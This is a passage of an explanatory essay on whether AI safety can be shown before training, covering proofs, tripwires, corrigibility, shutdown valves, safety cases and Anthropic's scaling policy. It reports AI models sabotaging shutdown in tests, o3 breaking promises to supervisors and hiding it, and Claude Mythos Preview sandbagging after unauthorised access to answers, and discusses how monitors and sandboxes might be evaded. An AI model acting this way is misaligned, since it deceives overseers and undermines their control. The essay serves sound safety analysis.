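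The model had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattices that roughly halves the strength of its keys. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a target, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes under four hours on a large server. The full-sized versions remain impractical to break, but restoring their strength would have made HAWK too bulky to compete with other schemes. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day.

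Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote and which the blog warns may contain errors, explains that HAWK's proof is still correct, but the attack solves the problem that the proof assumes to be hard. HAWK therefore adds a third kind of failure to Dai's two, a correct proof of the right property that depends on a false assumption. Experts already knew most of what the attack required. Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, had co-written the paper showing that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but he and his co-authors said at the time that it did not affect HAWK.

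Arguments that a system is *unsafe* can fail in the same way. In June 2026, four researchers published a far more powerful attack on HAWK, which would work if four plausible assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days building it with AI models and found that one assumption appeared to be false. A number that governs how many attempts the attack needs grew about 360-fold when he doubled the size of the problem.

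Cryptographers could settle both questions because they could run the attacks, and HAWK's failure hurt nobody because nobody had deployed it. The builders of a superhuman AI would have no such harmless test. They could ask other AI models to look for flaws in the safety proof, since a model found in days what experts had missed in HAWK for years. But if the proof has a similar gap, the system it is supposed to restrain may be the first to find it. By the flawed-argument formula, the chance of such a gap would then matter more than any small risk the proof allows.

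### Is such a proof impossible in principle?

Some people argue that computer science rules out a proof of safety. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. If "friendly" is a property that some programs have and others lack, no general test for it can exist.

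Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). A checker that could always tell whether a program will harm people would have to handle a program that first runs some harmless program, T, and then harms people if T ever stops. To answer correctly, the checker would have to determine whether T stops. No checker can do this for every T, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

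This result is correct, but the same reasoning would apply to pocket calculators. A program could add two numbers correctly unless some complicated calculation finished, in which case its answer would be off by one. No method can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it always adds correctly. Engineers still make reliable calculators because they only have to verify one program, which they have written so that they can understand it. A checker can also return "unknown". If the developer rejects every design that gets this answer, it will lose some safe designs, but the theorem will never cause it to approve an unsafe one. A bad specification could still cause it to do so.

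The reply is strongest when people develop a design and its proof together. Today's developers train a network first and try to understand it afterwards, so their checker might return "I don't know" every time. Better methods might overcome this practical obstacle. Alfonseca's argument also becomes relevant again if an AI may run any program that a user gives it, because a guarantee would have to cover all those programs. The AI could refuse to run the ones it can't verify, but that would make it less useful.

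### When AI writes the proofs

In the 2012 discussion of Karnofsky's objection, one commenter expected people to build the first self-improving AI with help from earlier machines "much better than humans about formal reasoning, finding proofs and so on". The commenter thought this help would reduce the risk but not remove it. Machines of roughly this kind now exist and write many proofs.

Many of these proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A reader who trusts the checker doesn't have to understand the proof or trust the AI that wrote it. The checker can be very small, and Dalrymple and colleagues refer to one with a few hundred lines of code. Saarinen predicts that conferences will begin to require machine-checkable proofs for papers that depend on proofs.

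This nearly eliminates the first of Dai's failures, a mistake in the proof itself, but does much less to prevent the others. In the earlier calculation about Friendly AI teams, a team had an 80% chance of avoiding each of five errors, and so a 33% chance of avoiding all five. If perfect checking removes the risk of a mistaken proof, the team's chance rises to 0.8^4, or 41%.

Somebody still has to decide what the AI should prove. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that a machine-checked proof depends heavily on how its author stated the theorem, and that judging the statement often requires a human expert. Anthropic had this sort of difficulty with another of Claude's results, an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Claude found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to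 become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run it and see whether the forged signature passed.

Ammann expects the same shift in AI safety. As proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will have to examine these most carefully. An AI told to write a program for a medicine pump that never returns more than 100 could meet the specification with a program that always returns zero. The checker would accept that program even though the patient would get no medicine.

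AI can also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and looking for cases in which two versions disagree. For the pump, it might ask whether the engineers meant to allow −500. Such questions would catch many oversights, but they can't settle what people ought to want, and relying on them requires some trust in the AI. Ammann's list of open questions for the programme includes whether the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Automatic proof helps less with world models, because they have to match the facts. A proof can derive the consequences of an assumption about human cells or an electricity grid, but only observation can show whether the assumption is true.

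### Tripwires and a last judge

If a proof may be mistaken, a developer would want the system to stop when something goes wrong. Yudkowsky described two such fallbacks in an online discussion.

A tripwire is code that suspends the AI when it detects a particular warning sign. Yudkowsky's example detects that the AI is forming a goal of deceiving its programmers, before the AI has begun to look for a way to do it. If the AI can rewrite its own code, it must also want to keep the tripwire. Its goals would have to rank being suspended and examined above carrying on with what it otherwise thinks best. Yudkowsky called this a hard open problem.

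The other fallback is a human "last judge", who watches for trouble that nobody knows how to describe in code. The judge might see that a plan is monstrous even though it breaks no written rule. But people can only judge what they can see and understand, and a deceptive system might show them something harmless.

Yudkowsky regarded both as ways to discover that a whole approach is unsafe while there is still time to abandon it. He thought it suicidal to fix the detected problem and declare the AI back on track. An invented example shows why. Suppose only one design in ten is safe, and a tripwire stops 90% of the unsafe ones and none of the safe ones. A developer that tries one design and gives up if it fails has a 9% chance of running an unsafe system. A developer that keeps trying new designs until one passes has a 47% chance, because 10 safe and 9 unsafe designs would pass out of every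 100.

Others in the discussion defended using many imperfect safeguards. If an AI had a 50% chance of defeating each of three independent safeguards, it would have a 12.5% chance of defeating them all. One critic replied that a superhuman AI would find a single weakness common to all three, which would leave the chance at 50%. A defender complained that this gave the AI magical powers. Neither could show whether the safeguards would fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's programs had not.

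### Why an off switch is hard to specify

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky tried to design an AI without this problem. A corrigible AI lets its developers correct it or shut it down.

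Suppose the AI values finishing its work at 10. If its designers set the value of shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button at 5, the AI does better if nobody presses it, so it has a reason to hide or disable the button. If they set it at 15, the AI does better if somebody presses the button, so it may press it itself or frighten people into doing so.

Soares and his co-authors examine a compromise called utility indifference, which continually adjusts the value of shutdown so that the AI expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. The AI then has no reason to interfere with people's choice, but it also has no reason to keep its ability to shut down. It may remove the shutdown code to save a little computing time, and it has no reason to give an off switch to another AI it builds to help with its work. The researchers found no proposal that met all their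 requirements and left the problem open.

In artificial tests, several recent AI models have sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. How often they do this depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

A newer proposal uses what looked like a fault in the last example. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests making shutdown the AI's main goal, but putting the button out of its reach until it becomes dangerously capable. The AI would then shut itself down, much as a pressure valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

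The designers give the AI two objectives, to shut itself down if it can and otherwise to be helpful. They place it inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak and the outer one is as strong as possible, with a simple, fast and reliable off switch between them. If the AI can leave the inner sandbox, it presses the switch; otherwise it does its work, because that is the best it can achieve.

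The designers must also provide an exit for every ability that would worry them. If they fear that the AI will gain free access to the internet, they can set up a public website that shuts it down as soon as anyone visits. The AI can then reach its goal immediately by visiting the site or persuading a person to visit it. If they fear manipulation, they can let the AI shut itself down by solving puzzles about what people think and feel, which should be easier than manipulating a real person.

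Conitzer raises many objections himself. The AI might destroy the world to make sure that it stays off. It might create other AIs to confirm that it has really shut down, or delay while it prepares a backup plan. He therefore wants it to shut down quickly and with little effect on anything else, but "little effect" is hard to specify. The exact goal is also hard to choose. An AI whose only goal is to press the button may find a way to press it and keep running, while one whose only goal is to be off may choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests the combined goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

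A well-designed valve might also fail because the AI doesn't pursue the goal its designers intended. If training rewards a model for completing every task, the model might put off shutdown until it has finished its secondary work, perhaps after making large changes to the world. The AI might develop other aims, or decide to help similar AIs shut down first, hoping they would do the same for it. And if the valve works for years, people may come to depend on the system, which could one day find a way to shut down and leave them without it.

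He then asks what would have to be true for the valve to be certain to work. He describes an AI by its levels of various abilities and makes four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous combination of abilities, there is a lower combination that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Before developers build the dangerous AI, they will build and finish testing one whose abilities lie between the two.
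3. That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger AI.

It follows that nobody will ever build the dangerous AI, because a weaker one would shut itself down first and development would stop.

The logic is easy to check, so any doubt is about the assumptions. Suppose a single score measures ability, and a model can use the exit once it scores 50 and becomes dangerous at 70. If successive models score 45, 60 and 75, the second one shuts itself down, which gives a warning. If the score jumps from 45 to 75, the first model that can leave is already dangerous. And if designers overlook an ability, they will provide no exit for it.

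Before training, an outsider could inspect the sandboxes, the button and the list of dangerous abilities, but nobody could yet observe whether the AI will want to press the button. Conitzer therefore offers the valve as an addition to other safeguards and warns against false confidence in it. The valve may still help if some of the assumptions fail, since an AI might reach one of the exits before it gains an ability the designers overlooked.

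The fourth assumption is about how developers behave. A system that keeps switching itself off is useless to its developer, and the easiest fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer worries that competing developers would do this repeatedly. If the AI becomes dangerous at 70, a developer could raise the exit from 50 to 60 and the valve would still work, but if it then raised the exit to 75, the AI would become dangerous before it could switch itself off.

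## Can a developer make a convincing safety case before or during training?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. It sets out the kind of assumptions about the world that a proof or a shutdown valve depends on, such as how quickly AI abilities will grow, and supports them with whatever evidence the developer has. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries write safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the practice emerged after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics objected that companies could follow every design rule without properly assessing whether their systems were safe.

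### Claims, arguments and evidence

A company planning to train a new model might claim that the model will not copy itself to outside computers during training. It could argue that the model will lack the skill to get past the company's security, and that monitoring would catch any attempt. As evidence, it could offer tests in which earlier models tried to break out, and drills in which staff tried to evade the monitors. A reviewer can then challenge each step. For example, the drills may have been too easy, or the new model may turn out much stronger than the ones tested.

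The developer must also state what level of risk is acceptable and under what conditions its argument holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million. Their sketch allows for a year of improvements in the software around the model and for some further training. Once the model goes beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use. Both figures are illustrations, but if the system were in use for a year, they would differ by a factor of 10,000.

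A safety case can also give false comfort, because the people who write it want to reach a particular conclusion. After a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues want both, with outside experts writing a risk case against the developer's safety case and a regulator hearing the two sides as if the AI system were on trial. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most people who use them think they do.

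Buhl and colleagues write mainly about deployment decisions, but they say a safety case could also inform a decision to begin training. In some fields, companies write the case before building a system and update it throughout the system's life. An AI developer could do the same by sketching its case when it plans a training run. The sketch would have many gaps, but an outsider could see which claims still lacked evidence and ask which results would make the company abandon the plan.

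### Infant, prisoner, honest man

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because he is in jail, because he doesn't steal, or because the head of a security firm says it is safe.

In an *inability* argument, the developer argues that its system could not cause a catastrophe even without any restrictions. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so testers use safer stand-in tasks, such as answering questions about biological weapons instead of making one. One success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way or that the model held back. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to train the model on examples of people doing the task and then test it again. The developer must also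 show that its testers are about as inventive as the people, or the AI, that might cause harm.

The jail represents *control*. The developer accepts that the system might do great harm if it were free, and argues that monitoring, isolation and other restrictions will prevent that harm. Testers assume the system will try its best strategy for getting around the restrictions, so they search for strategies that work. The safety case also depends on nobody being able to steal the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the restrictions.

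In an argument from *trustworthiness*, a developer claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but won't. The developer needs evidence that the system behaves well in a wide range of conditions, including rare ones that testers may never think of, and that it won't stop behaving well when it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expected that this would probably require fundamental advances in research.

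*Deference* means accepting the judgement of AI advisers that another system is safe. The advisers must be honest and at least as reliable as human experts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of its misalignment assessment by the company's own model, Claude. This is a small step towards deference, but its obvious weakness is that Claude might not be honest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

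The four arguments differ in how much of their evidence can exist before the model does.

| Argument | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Tests of earlier models and a forecast | Tests of unfinished versions | Tests of the finished model with the best available tools |
| Control | Working safeguards, tested on earlier models | Attempts by unfinished versions to get past them | Attempts by the finished model |
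| Trustworthiness | Results of similar training on other models | Changes in behaviour as training continues | Behaviour in varied tests and in real work |
| Deference | The advisers' record and their opinion of the plan | Their opinion of unfinished versions | Their opinion of the finished model |

A developer can prepare more of the evidence for a control case in advance than for any other kind of safety case, because it can build the monitors and isolated computers before it trains the model. But safeguards that contain a weaker model may not contain a stronger one, so a control case made before training needs a forecast of the model's abilities almost as much as an inability case does.

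### What scaling laws can and cannot forecast

Developers can forecast some results of training well. A language model's average error in predicting the next word, called its loss, falls in a regular way as the developer uses more computing power. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law and often write it as

L = E + A / C^b

where L is the loss, C is the computing power and E is a floor that more computing power cannot remove. Researchers estimate E, A and b from small models and extend the curve to a large one. If, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power removes 20% of the loss above the floor, three such increases leave 0.8³, or 51%, of it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes an accurate forecast of the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI also predicted its success rate on a set of programming exercises,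 but it reported that some abilities remained hard to predict.

The loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and a dangerous ability may depend on a small part of it. Steady progress on the steps of a task can also produce a sudden change in how often a model completes the whole task. If a hypothetical cyberattack requires 50 steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 61% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 95%. A developer that tested only the whole attack would see a sudden jump from a nearly harmless model to a dangerous one.

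Clymer and colleagues recommend testing a model on parts of a dangerous task and on easier versions of it, so that the developer can show a margin of safety. In the invented example, tests of single steps would have given a warning. Such tests work only if the testers know which steps matter, and a capable model may find a route they have not considered. Scaling laws for loss also leave out much of what happens after pre-training, when further training, better instructions and new tools can make the same model considerably more capable.

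Some companies already rely on forecasts about future models. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind set alert thresholds and assumed that if a model stayed below them, no model the company developed before the next regular round of tests would reach the dangerous level either. Anthropic's 2025 assessment of sabotage risk covered existing models, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company also meant it to apply to future models within a stated scope. An outsider who accepts such an extension has some assurance about a model before it exists, but that assurance is only as reliable as the judgement that the new model will resemble the old ones.

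Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt such judgements. AI agents improved at programming so quickly between February and December that a safety margin measured at the start of the year could have disappeared by the end. In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. One limitation of its case on misalignment, according to its August risk report, is that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

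Even measuring a model that already exists can leave its risks uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November and drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If specialists cannot settle this months after training, a forecast made before training should have a wide margin of error. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over the next few months.

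### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Developers can't tell from a forecast of a model's abilities how it will use them. They mostly judge that from its behaviour in tests, but a model that pursues only a good score may behave as well in tests as one that pursues its developers' aims.

A good test result can be weak evidence that a model is well-intentioned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the test there is a 20% chance that the model's only goal is to score well. If such a model would pass 95% of the time and a well-intentioned one 99% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 19%. More tests of the same kind will help little if the model recognises them all as tests.

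In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and the training strengthens whatever earns high scores. A model trained this way might learn to do what its users and developers want, or what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell these two kinds of model apart. The two aims usually call for the same behavior, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs to make them conflict.

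The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents for one copy described a world in which the grader rewards one style of programming and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. No document showed an AI following either preference, so neither copy could imitate an example. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared what the copies wrote.

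For a style f, such as using double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = R(grader rewards f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader rewards the opposite, users prefer f)

where R is the share of answers in which the model uses f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers described only one party's preference at a time, and this failed because models assumed that the other parties agreed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for instance, reasoned that the leadership would approve of whatever European law required.

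The team checked the method on three models that it had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, how strongly the model sided with one over the other changed comparatively little, so the shift seems specific to the grader.

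Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment using honesty instead. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
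| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. In one answer, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would check whether the task was complete, and broke its promise without telling the supervisor. The difference between the versions also appeared in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

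The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% measured afterward does not mean that they taught an honest model to lie. But learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that the model was honest.

These findings come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on some tasks. Safety training might have reduced the effect, though the researchers fear it could teach such a model more about what graders look for. They also had to adjust their method many times before it worked, so a developer who found no gap in a new model could not be sure none existed. A future model might even detect that someone had planted its beliefs.

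The study still weakens two kinds of evidence for a safety case. Reassuring early results may not hold for the finished model, because the tendency to please the grader can grow during training. Good scores support an argument from trustworthiness only if the developer can show that the model would behave the same way without a grader. Tests meant to show that a model can't do something are also unreliable if the model hides its abilities. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

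### Reusing Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case, claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It offered test results as evidence that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

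In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) praise the case's clear structure but question several steps. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. DeepMind had also assumed that people under normal supervision cannot do severe harm, and concluded that a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to do such harm.

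The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a programming error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, and both events were accidents. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that someone with the right access can do enormous damage with one change that ordinary checks miss, so a scheming model with that access might need to avoid notice only once.

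In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which describes a team's attempt to use the same case for a practical decision. The exercise was set at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. The company's chief executive wants a programming agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, four people played the company's safety experts and decision-makers. They hoped to build RobotCorp's safety case around DeepMind's, as a carmaker might rely on a brake supplier's.

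DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp. It covered use inside Google and relied on Google's supervision, which customers do not get with the model. Its limit on harm was also far too high. RobotCorp wanted losses below $10 million, while the reviewers had taken $1 billion as severe. Finally, both DeepMind and the reviewers had found objections to the safety argument, and nobody had answered them.

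Barrett and colleagues argue that what DeepMind called an inability case was really a control case, because it relied on supervision. RobotCorp therefore had to design its own controls, including checks on the agent's code and changes to the robots in case harmful code got through. Its draft safety case covered three months, and any change of model required a new check before the agent could add code again. Even with these measures, the team could not justify using the agent, so it changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should invest in more controls and evidence.

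The trial was a role-play with no real robots, and it mainly tested a method for showing that decision-makers understand a safety case. It also found a problem that real customers would share. A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know what the model cannot do in any setting, but the developer's case may only cover what it cannot do under the developer's own supervision. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working soon for the most capable models, citing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They know of no replacement that would show a model is safe everywhere because its aims are good.

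### An argument with an expiry date

Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest real safety arguments so far. Outside reviewers have tended to accept their conclusions more readily than their arguments. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were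 not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

When a model's risk is low because its abilities are limited, the risk can rise quickly as models become more capable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. If it is able to, there is a 20% chance that it has dangerous aims and that the safeguards fail. The total risk is 0.2%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and nothing else changes, the risk is 10%, or 50 times as high.

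Developers expected that they would eventually be unable to argue that their models lack dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy says that a safety case about misalignment may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations" and will later need restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the models' tendencies. Clymer and colleagues predicted a similar order in March 2024, when they judged that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing the outcomes they worried about. They rated tests for dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak for very capable systems, because an AI that could do half of all mental work would probably have some of the abilities the tests look for.

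Developers are often trying to create those abilities. DeepMind's reviewers point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so the company's ordinary work could invalidate its own safety case. They ask developers to state in advance which observations would invalidate their case.

The company planning next spring's training run is in a worse position. It wants a system that can carry out long projects alone and help design its successor, so an inability case would hold only if the project failed. Before training starts, the company would have to show either that its safeguards can control a model much stronger than any it has tested them on, or that its training gives the model good aims as well as good scores.

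## Can a developer bind itself in advance to stop?

A developer that cannot show before training that its next model will be safe can still make an if-then commitment, which is a promise to adopt stated safeguards, or to stop, if an AI system reaches a stated dangerous ability. This takes less foresight than a safety case, because nobody has to predict when the system will reach that ability. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first company policy built on such promises. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

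Before training starts, an outsider can read a developer's promise to stop, but has to judge whether the developer will keep it when doing so would hurt its business.

### The parts of a commitment

Suppose a company promises that if its model can guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters that block nearly all requests for such help. That ability is the capability threshold, which triggers the promise, and the filters are the required safeguard. The company also needs a test to show whether the model has reached the threshold. Finally, it must hold the model back if the filters aren't ready. This is a pause commitment, a promise to halt training or release when required safeguards are missing.

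The threshold may be hard to define. Anthropic concedes that its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and has redefined it twice in 2026. In February the trigger was a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In April the company specified that this meant progress in AI's abilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, or ninefold together. Two such years compressed into one would mean 81-fold growth, so a year of 40-fold growth, about 1.7 times the normal pace, would fall short.

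The test may not give a clear answer. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to bring out its full abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026).

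A commitment may require a safeguard that does not exist. Anthropic left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined in 2023, hoping to fill them in later. One security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites. A developer can also relax a requirement shortly before it has to meet it. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks in question.

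A promise to stop must specify what stops, who decides and what would allow work to resume. A promise that covers only release leaves the company free to use a dangerous model internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise includes no threshold or test other than the beliefs of the people who would have to stop.

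### Why promises to stop tend to lapse

Suppose a developer would lose 10 units by stopping, through lost sales, staff and standing in the race, and 4 units by breaking its promise to stop, through damage to its reputation. If it considers only its own losses, it breaks the promise and ends up 6 units better off. It keeps the promise if the penalty for breaking it rises above 10, or if rivals stop too and its loss from stopping falls below 4. The table includes two more hypothetical variations.

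| Situation | Cost of stopping | Expected cost of going ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer would stop alone | 10 | 4 | It breaks the promise |
| The penalty rises to 12 | 10 | 12 | It stops |
| Rivals stop too | 3 | 4 | It stops |
| The penalty is 12, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone notices | 10 | 6 | It breaks the promise |
| It can rewrite the promise first, at a cost of 2 | 10 | 2 | It rewrites the promise |

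The developer may have been sincere when it promised to stop. Suppose stopping would mean a loss of 10, and the developer saw a 10% chance of ever having to do it. The expected loss was then 1, so the promise was worth making if it brought goodwill worth 2 from staff, customers and officials. By the time the danger arrives, the developer has already benefited from the goodwill and faces the full loss of 10.

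A developer that cares about the public will also count the harm it expects to cause by going ahead. But if it believes less careful rivals would cause most of that harm anyway, it may count only its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what its rivals already pose. Marginal risk can be small even when the total danger is large.

On this reasoning, developers should keep promises more often when doing so demands less of them, and Anthropic's record so far fits. It put the stricter safeguards in place in 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. In October 2026 it also met a public goal for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters, nearly three months ahead of its target date, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That goal was not binding, so reputational pressure may be enough when the work is manageable. Neither case shows what the company would do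 if it had to give up its competitive position.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

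Anthropic's restrictions had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023, a footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, the exception no longer required such an emergency. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to act.

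Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Karnofsky, who had doubted the Singularity Institute's plans in 2012, led the rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moved many of the stronger safeguards to the second list. For example, it recommends that all developers protect against theft by state-level hackers, but it no longer promises to do so on its own. It kept the safeguards it already had in place.

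| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The exception now covers rivals without equivalent safeguards; an overall argument about a model's abilities replaces fixed tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic adds thresholds and stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance |
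| 2.2 | May 2025 | The security standard excludes sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | The pause commitment goes; risk reports and public safety goals come in |
| 3.1 | Early April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies the research threshold and says it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | Late April 2026 | An outside trust gains powers over external review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
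| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic redefines the research threshold again; fewer staff see the complete risk reports |

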